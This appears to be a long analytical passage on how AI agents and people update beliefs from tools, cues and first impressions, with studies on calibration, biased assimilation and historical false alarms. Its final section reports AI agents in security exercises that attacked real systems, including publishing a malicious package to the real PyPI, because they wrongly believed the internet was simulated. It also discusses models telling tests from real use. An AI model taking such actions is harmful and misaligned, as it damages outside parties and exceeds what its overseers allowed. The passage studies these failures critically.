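The kind of tool may also affect an agent's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without a tool, with a tool it had only been told how to use, and with a tool it had practised using in training. They tested it on factual questions with a search engine and on mathematical problems with a tool that ran Python code. They then averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers, using only the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

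| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A program with a mistake in it often crashes, and the error message is evidence that something is wrong. A search engine returns passages whether or not they contain the answer, so getting results has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the light at Three Mile Island that showed only that the command had been sent. The model still seems to treat getting results as support for its answer.

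The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the tool or the task caused the difference, because the model never used search for mathematics or code for factual questions. The word "dichotomy" also overstates the contrast. Even after training, the model was 87% to 89% confident when it used code and its answers were all wrong.

### When a misleading tool is worse than none

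An overconfident agent can still benefit from its tools if they are usually right. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they are not. The researchers kept the agent, its instructions and its available actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned accurate evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. For HotpotQA, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages. In a smaller test with school mathematics problems, a calculator gave answers that were wrong by about 10%.

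The HotpotQA scores below measure how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. FEVER is a set of factual claims to verify. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of questions on which the tool could mislead the agent before the agent would do better with no evidence. This assumes that on each question the tool is either accurate throughout or misleading throughout.

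| Task and model | Accurate | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could answer many of the questions without search, so a good tool could help it less and a bad one could harm it more. It would do better without search if search misled it on more than about a fifth of questions. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost none of the questions on its own, so a bad tool could do it little harm.

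Qwen2.5-7B also did poorly when the wrong pages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. It scored 9.5, still well below 22.3. It recovered to 39.1 when only the first result was wrong and later ones were accurate. Better search in the accurate condition raised that score to 54.9 but did not change the other two.

These scores don't prove that the agents believed the misleading evidence. With the wrong pages, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 steps on average, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps. An agent that gets no evidence has an obvious reason to stop and answer from memory. Believing the misleading evidence and searching until the steps run out both come from misjudging the tool, because an agent that recognised the tool as useless would have stopped using it.

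### Is spotting bad feedback enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tried two simple repairs. Warning the agent in its instructions that tool output might be unreliable helped only a little. The second repair was a filter that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavily corrupted results, the filter rejected nearly all the bad evidence and the researchers recorded no case of it accepting any, but the agent's answers improved only modestly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made things worse.

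An agent that rejects its evidence has to rely on what it already knows. On HotpotQA, this knowledge was worth about 22 points to Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 to Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect detector of bad feedback can bring an agent back to about the level it reaches with its own knowledge, but the agent needs another source of information to do better. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether filtering helped more on individual questions that the model was more likely to know the answer to. It tended to, but the result fell short of the threshold they had set in advance.

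Repeating a query is a poor test of some tools. The faulty calculator returned the same wrong answer each time it got the same sum, so two matching answers would have been no evidence that the answer was correct.

The agent's expressions of doubt did not show that it had discounted the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer and more hesitant text when the feedback was harmful. More hedging after the first search was associated with failure. An operator who reads "this may not be reliable" in an agent's log should check whether the agent's next action changed.

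### Rewarding agents for honest confidence

Perhaps training can do more than a warning. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model has no reason to report its confidence accurately. A method called RLCR, which its developers first tried on models that answer without tools, subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

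1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

As with the Brier score, an agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. If its answer has probability p of being right, that expected reward is p². But this weakens the incentive to answer hard questions correctly. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a reward for accuracy alone, so an agent can give any answer, state zero confidence and lose almost no reward.

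Xuan and colleagues tested this reward on search agents and proposed one that keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one

The reward is now at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. If the weights β₁ and β₂ are both 1, an honest agent with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p², so the same improvement from 0 to 10% adds 0.11. Honesty maximizes expected reward only if the weights are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent that was 50% sure would maximize its expected reward by reporting 67% confidence.

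The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| With the full squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| With a third of the squared error | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Xuan and colleagues' version | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The full penalty produced an agent that usually answered wrongly and correctly predicted that it would. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its accuracy on Natural Questions under this penalty, but its accuracy on a set of less familiar questions fell from 41% to 24%. Separating the rewards improved calibration in all three models that Xuan and colleagues trained, with little or no loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved, which could not have been achieved by correcting the finished forecasts.

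After the training, stated confidence still differed from the actual success rate by about 30 percentage points on average. The gains carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to a live search service. The same reward also helped an agent that solved mathematics problems with code, though its expected calibration error (ECE) on the difficult AIME 2024 problems only fell from 0.69 to 0.57. The three models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the pattern changes with size.

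### Agents that stop asking useful questions

In these experiments, the agents usually got a result relevant to the question, but some tasks require an agent to work out what to ask. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated doctor who questions a patient before choosing a diagnosis, and an assistant that learns a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. The paper splits the work into choosing actions that gather information and updating beliefs when the information arrives.

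Training that rewarded only the final result raised the agents' scores, but their questions became no more informative and they got only slightly better at using the answers. Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking*, because each weakness prevents training from correcting the other. Suppose a good question would raise an ideal doctor's confidence in the right diagnosis by 20 percentage points. An agent that updates a tenth as much on the answer raises its confidence by only two points, so asking the question hardly affects its reward and training hardly reinforces good questions. And if the agent asks questions that the patient can't answer, it gets no practice in using answers.

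To test the first half of this explanation, the researchers kept the agents' questions the same but used a stronger method to update the beliefs. The quality of the questions was then much more closely related to final success, which showed that the agents had been asking useful questions but making poor use of the answers.

In another test, they replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown". Before training, this lowered the score of the agent playing the doctor from 41 to 31. After training, it lowered the score only from 61 to 56, so the agent had improved at the task while coming to depend less on what the patient said. The agent also stuck to its initial judgement more often. Some of this may be real skill, since an agent that has learned to get more from the opening description needs fewer answers. But the habit would be dangerous if the opening description were misleading.

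Zou and colleagues' remedy is to change how much credit each step gets for a result during training. A question gets more credit if it brought out a new fact and less if it brought out nothing. They report that this improved final scores by up to 60 points across nine tasks. The method needs a rough signal of whether each step was useful, which is easy to get when a patient either supplies a new fact or doesn't, but harder when a tool may return something new and false.

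### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Another approach leaves belief updating to ordinary software. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program carries out the predict and update steps of hidden-state tracking. It then gives the language model a list of possible states with their probabilities, and the model chooses an action. The model never receives the record of past actions and readings.

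In the tiger problem, an agent that hears the tiger on the left, then the right, then the left should hold the same belief as one that hears left, left, right. A language model may act differently in the two cases because the texts differ. The design addresses this weakness by having the engine give the model the same 85% probability that the tiger is on the left for both sequences.

Chattopadhayay and Halder set four conditions. The engine must be able to update its record using only the latest action and reading. The record must keep everything relevant to predicting the hidden state and the next reading, and it must take the form of probabilities. The agent's choice must depend only on this record. They prove that an agent meeting these conditions earns exactly the same reward as its decision rule would in the standard mathematical treatment of such problems, so the best such rule does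 as well as one that uses the full history.

The proof does not show whether the language model's rule is a good one, since a model that always opened the left door would satisfy all four conditions. Chattopadhayay and Halder's design instructs the model to maximise its immediate expected reward, which is not always the best policy. If each sound indicates the tiger's side only 65% of the time, a model following this instruction would open a door once it had heard four more sounds from one side than the other, whereas the best policy is to wait until the difference is five.

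The larger assumption is that someone has already listed every possible state and supplied the correct probability of each change and each reading. This is feasible for the payment service. A designer could even include the monitor's condition, so that the engine tracked all four combinations of a working or failed service and a live or dead monitor. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that browses the web or repairs software. If the list is wrong, the engine's probabilities will be wrong too, and the language model can't detect the error from the raw readings because it doesn't receive them. The engine flags a problem only when it gets a reading to which it assigns zero probability.

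There is still little evidence that the design works. The abstract describes tests on the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, with six other methods, ten variations of the design and a repeat with an open model. According to the methods section, the cost of running language models limited the study to three other methods, three variations and no open model, with 40 matched runs for each main comparison.

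### Remedies tested only on single answers

Researchers have tried all the remedies described so far on agents, though only on small models or in artificial settings. Lin and colleagues also describe Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates an agent's chance of success from features of its whole run. Its developers tested it on eight sets of agent tasks. Most of the evidence for several better-known methods comes from single answers.

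One method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree in meaning. Researchers have extended this to agents that look up documents, but it is hard to apply to agents in general, because rerunning a task that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment, and two commands with different wording may do the same thing. Another method is to train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is true. A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step, but Lin and colleagues found no study of whether one trained on factual questions can detect a mistaken action in a long task.

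*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, say 90%. The guarantee requires that the new cases and the ones used to set up the method be equally likely to appear in any order. An agent's steps break this condition because each one depends on what the agent did before.

### Telling a test from real use

An agent's surroundings include whether it is being tested or its actions have real effects. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked for the probability that each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents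 at work than on ordinary chats.

These figures measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, but calibration also depends on how common tests are. If a model's scores for tests and for real use follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model with an AUC of 0.83 can correctly flag 75% of tests while wrongly flagging 25% of real uses. Its "test" verdicts then have a likelihood ratio of 3 for test versus real use, and its "real" verdicts have a ratio of 1/3.

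| Share of cases that are tests | Probability of a test after reading "test" | Probability of a test after reading "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% |

A model that learned, when half its cases were tests, to estimate a 75% chance of being tested would be far too confident in ordinary use, where tests may be rare. A model whose experience was almost entirely tests could also interpret the signs of real use correctly and still put the probability of a test at 97%.

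## How can one weak signal change the reading of a whole situation?

Whether an agent is in a test changes what its other readings mean, so it is a different kind of question from whether the payment service is down. Suppose the service's provider runs occasional drills in which staff make every monitor sound an alarm, whether or not the service is working. Alarms during a drill carry no information about the service, so an operator who knows a drill is under way should ignore alarms that would otherwise be overwhelming evidence of a failure. "This is a drill" and "the network link is broken" are both *situation-wide hypotheses*, meaning that each fixes how likely every later observation is. The second is the hypothesis that made long runs of alarms so unconvincing earlier.

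A single, easily overlooked word can be strong enough evidence to establish a hypothesis like this. Suppose 1% of alarm messages come from drills, and the word "exercise" appears in 90% of drill messages and 0.1% of the rest. Seeing the word multiplies the odds of a drill by 900, which raises its probability from 1% to 90%. The operator is then right to reinterpret every screen in the room.

A weak signal can't justify changing the reading of a whole situation, but it can cause that change if an operator simply adopts whichever story is likelier. Suppose the operator puts the probability that a failure is a drill at 49%, then notices that the latest message is unusually well written, which is 1.1 times as likely in a drill. The probability rises to 51%, and the operator's other beliefs should shift about as little. An operator who adopts the likelier story will instead switch from treating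 the failure as real to treating it as staged, and will see the next customer complaint as part of the drill. People tend to overreact to a single weak signal, which makes this switch more likely. A small change in belief can justify reversing a decision that was close to its threshold, but the operator should still interpret new evidence almost as before.

### Ten cues and a perfect replica

Suppose an AI agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its environment is real and a 90% chance that it is simulated. It then sees ten independent cues, such as a web page with years of old comments. Each cue has a 95% chance of appearing if the environment is real and a 50% chance if it is simulated, so its likelihood ratio is 1.9. The first cue raises the probability of "real" to only 17%. Together, the ten cues multiply the odds by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, raising them from 1:9 to about 68:1, a probability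 of 98.6%.

Now suppose the agent responds to each cue by reasoning that a good simulation would show it too. The agent is then treating each cue as equally likely in a simulation and in reality, so its estimate stays at 10% however many cues it sees.

The remark is true of good simulations, but the agent has applied it to all simulations. To use it properly, the agent has to split "simulated" into two cases, a simple sandbox that shows each cue half the time and a perfect replica that shows each cue as often as reality does.

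| Hypothesis | Before the cues | Probability of all ten cues | After the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 59.9% | 97.6% |
| Simple sandbox | 89.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Perfect replica | 0.1% | 59.9% | 1.0% |

The replica fits the cues as well as reality does, so the odds of replica to reality stay at 1 to 100 no matter how many cues the agent sees. The probability of "real" therefore can't rise above about 99%. But almost all of the 90% that the agent gave to simulations in general was for sandboxes, which the cues have made very improbable, and that probability doesn't carry over to the replica.

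The result depends heavily on the 0.1%. If the agent had good reason to think that half of all simulations were perfect replicas, the ten cues would raise the probability of "real" only to 18%. If it had good reason to think that all of them were, it should stay at 10%. The agent therefore needs evidence about how good simulations usually are, such as what they cost to build and how often earlier ones had visible flaws, and it must choose the figure before it looks at the cues. Without such evidence, it should give perfect replicas a small share of the prior, because they are only one of many kinds of simulation and probably the hardest to build.

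An agent that believes in perfect replicas also has to accept that a missing cue is no evidence of a simulation. In the original example, a missing cue has a probability of 5% if the environment is real and 50% if it is simulated, so it lowers "real" from 10% to 1.1%. Suppose the agent counts missing cues in full but explains away the ones it sees. By its own estimates, it has a 54.5% chance of finding the cue and staying at 10%, and a 45.5% chance of not finding it and falling to 1.1%. Its average belief after looking would be about 6%, so it can predict that its belief will fall on average. A Bayesian agent can't predict this about itself, because it would already have lowered its belief. Dorst calls this requirement by its usual name, the *martingale property*, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*.

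The lopsided habit does the most harm when the environment is real. About one cue in twenty will still be missing, and the first missing cue lowers the agent's confidence that the environment is real to 1.1%. No number of later cues can raise it again.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, retell the philosopher Karl Popper's story about a similar habit. In 1919 Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case with his theory, though he had not seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case through the theory and then counted it as support.

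### A model of first impressions

Rabin and Schrag modelled an agent that sometimes misreads evidence against its current belief as support for it. Two hypotheses, A and B, start out equally likely. The agent receives independent signals, each of which indicates the true hypothesis with probability θ. When the agent leans towards one hypothesis, it reads supporting signals correctly but misreads each contrary signal as supporting with probability q. It doesn't know it misreads signals, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

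Suppose the agent leans towards A, but B is true. A signal appears to support A in two ways:

- It really does indicate A, which has probability 1 − θ.
- It indicates B and the agent misreads it, which has probability qθ.

The wrong belief appears to gain support, on average, if these add up to more than one half:

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2

Subtracting 1 − θ from both sides gives qθ > θ − 1/2, and dividing by θ gives

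q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If signals are right 60% of the time, an agent with a mistaken belief will on average see more evidence for it than against it once it misreads more than about 17% of contrary signals as support. If signals are right 90% of the time, it would have to misread more than 44% of them.

Above the threshold, more evidence may never correct the mistake. The table shows how often an agent that began with no opinion becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis after unlimited signals.

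| Share of contrary signals misread | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 22% |

An unbiased agent would always end up with the right answer, but an agent that misreads some of the evidence against its current belief may not. It does especially badly with weak signals, because they rarely overcome its misreadings. Rabin and Schrag show that when signals are weak enough, even a tiny rate of misreading will almost certainly preserve an initial wrong belief. In one of their examples, the agent starts out 60% confident of the wrong hypothesis, gets signals that are right 55% of the time, and misreads a third of the contrary ones, which gives it a 79% chance of never recovering.

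The agent that explains away each realistic cue makes a milder mistake, since it ignores contrary evidence instead of reversing it. Rabin and Schrag expect ignoring evidence to have similar effects. If the agent ignores a share q of contrary signals, supporting signals outnumber the contrary ones it notices when 1 − θ > θ(1 − q), or q > 2 − 1/θ. This threshold is double the earlier one, so at 60% accuracy the agent would have to ignore more than a third of contrary signals.

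In this model, a biased agent can be underconfident. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time and the agent misreads half of those that contradict its current belief. It perceives two signals for B, then three for A, and puts the probability of A at 75%. It may have misread the second signal, because it already favoured B. But it must have read the three signals for A correctly, because it didn't favour A until after the last one. An observer who knew about the bias and the order of the signals would put A at 87%. Rabin and Schrag prove, though, that the agent is overconfident on average across all possible histories. Its best guess is still right more often than not.

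All these results assume a rate of misreading, so the model can't show how biased people are. The model also keeps that rate constant, while real people may misread more as they grow more certain.

A 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, described by Rabin and Schrag, shows how a poor first look can interfere with a better one. About 90 people watched blurred pictures come into focus. Everyone finished at the same level of focus, but some started with a much heavier blur. Fewer than a quarter of them identified the pictures, compared with over half of those who started with a slight blur. This may only mean that early guesses stopped people from looking for other answers. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, however, found signs of active misreading in an experiment on choosing financial advisers. Almost two-thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with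 limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

John Darley and Paget Gross came closer to testing how a single cue affects how people interpret a whole situation. In 1983 they asked 70 students to judge a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some students learned that she came from a well-off family and others that she came from a poor one. Half of each group also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success.

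| Description of the girl's background | Estimated grade level without the video | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Poor | 3.90 | 3.71 |

The same answers widened the gap from 0.39 to 0.96 of a school year. All the students judged the same girl and differed only in what the experimenters had told them, so the first impression must have influenced how they interpreted her answers.

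### The same studies, opposite conclusions

In the best-known experiment on this subject, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the first study at 1.5 and the second at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and his colleagues called this *biased assimilation*. After reading both studies with their details and criticisms, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

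Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But Guess and Coppock argue that the original conclusion was wrong, because everyone in 1979 read the same mixture of studies, with no comparison group to show what effect the evidence had.

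In their own experiment, they randomly assigned people to read different numbers of studies on each side. Among people who began with moderate views, each study that supported deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by 0.24. For people with extreme views, the estimates were a rise of 0.15 and a fall of 0.31, though the estimated rise was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. People who disliked a study still moved towards its conclusion, or at least not away from it.

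Asking people how much their views have changed also gives a different answer from measuring those views before and after they see evidence. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found plenty of biased assimilation, and polarization in the changes people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared views before and after has found the two groups moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that people do become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but infrequently. So people do judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, but this usually seems to weaken its effect without reversing it.

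### When is an uneven reading rational?

Lord and his colleagues accepted judging a study partly by its conclusion. A report of a miraculous cure for cancer deserves more suspicion than a report that aspirin relieves headaches. But they objected to using that judgement of the study as further support for the belief that produced it.

Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a drill is under way and receives a message too garbled to identify. If drills and real failures garble messages equally often, the message is not evidence for either, and the probability of a drill should stay at 80%. The operator can still reasonably guess that the message was probably part of the drill. But if a clear drill message would triple the odds of a drill, and the operator treats the garbled message as a clear one, their estimate will wrongly rise to 92%.

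Jern, Chang and Kemp argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that even the step Lord and his colleagues condemned can be correct. In one of their examples, two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both correctly judge that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

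Mixed evidence can also strengthen opposite beliefs. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, two from class A and two from class B. A doctor assigns probabilities of 5% and 30% to the class A diseases and 25% and 40% to the class B diseases, so class B has a total probability of 65%. A test returns the true disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One test result is the 40% disease and another is the 5% disease. They can't both be right, and the second is much more likely to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class B rises to 82%. For a colleague who began with the 5% and 40% swapped and the 30% and 25% swapped, the same two results would lower the probability of class B from 35% to 18%.

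Someone who thought the death penalty strongly affected crime could likewise treat a study showing almost no effect as a fluke. Jern and colleagues claim only that the students in 1979 could have reasoned this way, given the published results.

They gave 417 participants a version of the medical problem to test whether people can reason like this. When participants were told that the two results couldn't both be accurate, 43% correctly became more certain of the likelier class of disease, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests named only the class. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. This suggests that some people make the rational inference, but many don't.

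Agents that start with the same probability that their environment is real can also end up disagreeing permanently. Suppose two agents both start at 10%, but one assigns nearly all the rest to simple sandboxes and the other to perfect replicas. After enough realistic cues, the first will be 99% sure that the environment is real, while the second will still be at about 10%. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues more generally that ideally rational agents can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

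These defences don't cover an agent that can predict which way its beliefs will move. The doctor can't predict this, because the tests might have pointed to other diseases. Dorst points out that people's opinions often do drift predictably, for example as they sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that this violates the martingale property. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he argues that such drift can still be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. His argument changes the standard Bayesian theory, so it can't justify predictable drift in an agent that claims to follow Bayes' rule.

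Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, offers a different defence. He begins with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If I believe something, I must also believe that any evidence against it is misleading, so it seems I can ignore such evidence. Kelly rejects this because two people who received the same evidence in different orders would end up with opposite beliefs. Following Gilbert Harman, he adds that new evidence may remove the justification for the original belief, and with it the reason for calling the evidence misleading.

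But Kelly thinks that people in these experiments mostly respond to unwelcome evidence by examining it more closely and searching harder for other explanations. They often find real faults in it, and a fault is just as real if the person who found it was hoping to find one. And a fact supports a hypothesis less once a plausible rival can explain it too.

Kelly's defence is the best case for an agent that wonders whether a good simulation would show the same cue. The agent is right to consider a simulation as a rival explanation. But the defence doesn't extend to implausible rivals invented just to explain the cue away, and how much a simulation can explain away depends on its prior probability.

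Kelly also accepts that a person who closely scrutinizes only one side ends up with a biased set of objections. Anyone who knows this should be less confident in the beliefs this bias has favored. An agent that asks whether a simulation could produce each realistic cue should also ask whether a real system could produce each odd one, because real companies also leave placeholder names and broken links in their software.

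### Two false reports of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have detected a real attack, and none had. The displays were showing data written to simulate an attack, which had got into the live warning system.

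The displays could not distinguish an attack from stray exercise data, because the data were designed to look like an attack. Seeing the same thing at several command posts added no evidence, since their displays had a common source. Suppose, for illustration, that stray exercise data are ten times as likely as an attack on any given morning, and that either would fill the displays. The probability of an attack is then 9%, which is far too high to ignore. If there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that all the stations would miss a large attack, the lack of any detection lowers the probability to about 0.01%. The stations could provide this evidence because the exercise data had not passed through them.

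Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov judged the reports false and told his superiors so. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but this was not yet evidence of a false alarm, because missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon in the first minutes. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the reports.

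Petrov interpreted a warning of attack using a theory about how a nuclear war would start. That theory could have led him to believe the warning, because a report of several hundred launches would have fitted it. His reasoning therefore differs from biased assimilation, though it may look similar. It also differs from believing that a situation is a perfect replica, since no cue can count against that belief. If five or fewer missiles would appear in 2% of real attacks and 80% of false alarms, the small number alone would lower the probability of an attack from 50% to 2.4%. Those figures are invented, and Petrov couldn't have known the true ones. An attacker might have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

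His reasoning would also have failed at NORAD in 1979, where the displays showed the large attack he would have expected in a real war. Although a small number of missiles helps to distinguish an attack from a faulty sensor, a large number could come from either an attack or an exercise, because the people who write exercises also expect a war to start with a large attack.

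## Why did AI agents take the real internet for a simulation?

At NORAD, exercise data was mistaken for a real attack. In 2026, several AI agents made the opposite mistake and attacked real computer systems they believed were part of an exercise. The agents ran on Claude, a family of models from Anthropic. Because these models write out their reasoning before each action, researchers can compare the agents' stated beliefs with the evidence the agents had.

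Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September. All four occurred in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The exercises came from a partner firm, Irregular. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic also didn't tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

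| Model | What it took the real systems to be | Some of its grounds | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Unfamiliar security certificates and a date in 2026 | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet | A missing public folder and very fast replies | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's name, and the fact that the model could reach it | The company's system stopped responding |
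| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | The machines had all started at the same time | It used up its text allowance |

Only Mythos 5 and the research model took the internet for a simulation. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but another configuration error prevented it from ending the task.

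### How Mythos 5 reached its conclusion

Mythos 5 was given the task of breaking into a fictional company. It read that someone there would install a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software, so it published a harmful one under the same name. Only the fictional company would have installed the package in a simulation, but it was published on the real internet, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that were scanning new packages.

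The model reached the internet at about action 30 of nearly 1,900. At action 81 it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, this was because the model didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and because the date on the computers was in 2026.

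The date was not evidence of a simulation, because a real computer shows 2026 in 2026, and so does a simulated one unless its builder has changed the clock. The inference works only if the model assumes that the year is really 2025 or earlier. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model made this assumption explicit by arguing that certificates on the real internet would carry dates in 2025. Models are trained on text that ends before people use them, so they should expect dates that look too late.

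The unfamiliar certificate authorities were slightly better evidence of a simulation, because a network that intercepts encrypted traffic presents its own certificates. But some ordinary companies also intercept their own traffic, and any authority newer than the model's training data would look unfamiliar too. Out-of-date knowledge could explain both signs, so the model should not have treated them as independent checks.

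Mythos 5 then interpreted later evidence to fit its conclusion that it was in a simulation. After finding many real websites, it wrote that this was a very elaborate simulated internet. When it needed a phone number to open an email account, it considered whether the simulation might include a text-message service. When it looked for money to pay for a number, it wondered whether the simulated payment company had a button for test payments. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A simulation with all these features would be extremely hard to build, so each new feature should have made the model less confident that it was in one. It never tested this systematically.

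### The same evidence without the context

Anthropic then showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked them whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The researchers did the same with the evidence the research model had gathered while deciding whether the internet was real.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances: evidence of a real system | 79% | 66% |
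| Original reasoning: real | 1% | 31% |
| Original reasoning: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original reasoning: ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| Original reasoning: no view | 27% | 7% |

The models could evidently recognise signs of the real internet, but they rarely did so during the runs. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the research model's figures come only from the period when it was examining the question, while Mythos 5's come from the whole run.

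The comparison within each column also has a weakness, because the separate instances were asked a direct question about each output and the original model wasn't. The original model had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to think "simulated" more likely from the start. But enough evidence of a real system should overcome a low prior for "real", and a low prior doesn't turn that evidence into evidence of a simulated system.

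For example, suppose the instructions justify only a 1% probability that the internet is real. Suppose also that each output is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and that 79 in 100 favour "real" while 21 favour "simulated". After 100 independent outputs, 58 more favour "real" than "simulated", which multiplies the odds by 1.1⁵⁸, or about 250, and raises the probability to 72%. After 200 outputs, it is 99.8%. Actual outputs are less independent than this, since many come from the same few websites, but Mythos 5 had nearly 1,900 actions in which to notice the pattern.

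If the separate instances were right, Mythos 5 must have interpreted at least 65% of the outputs that favoured "real" as signs of a simulation. In Rabin and Schrag's model of first impressions, a much lower rate, 37%, is enough that a mistaken belief seems to gain support as evidence accumulates.

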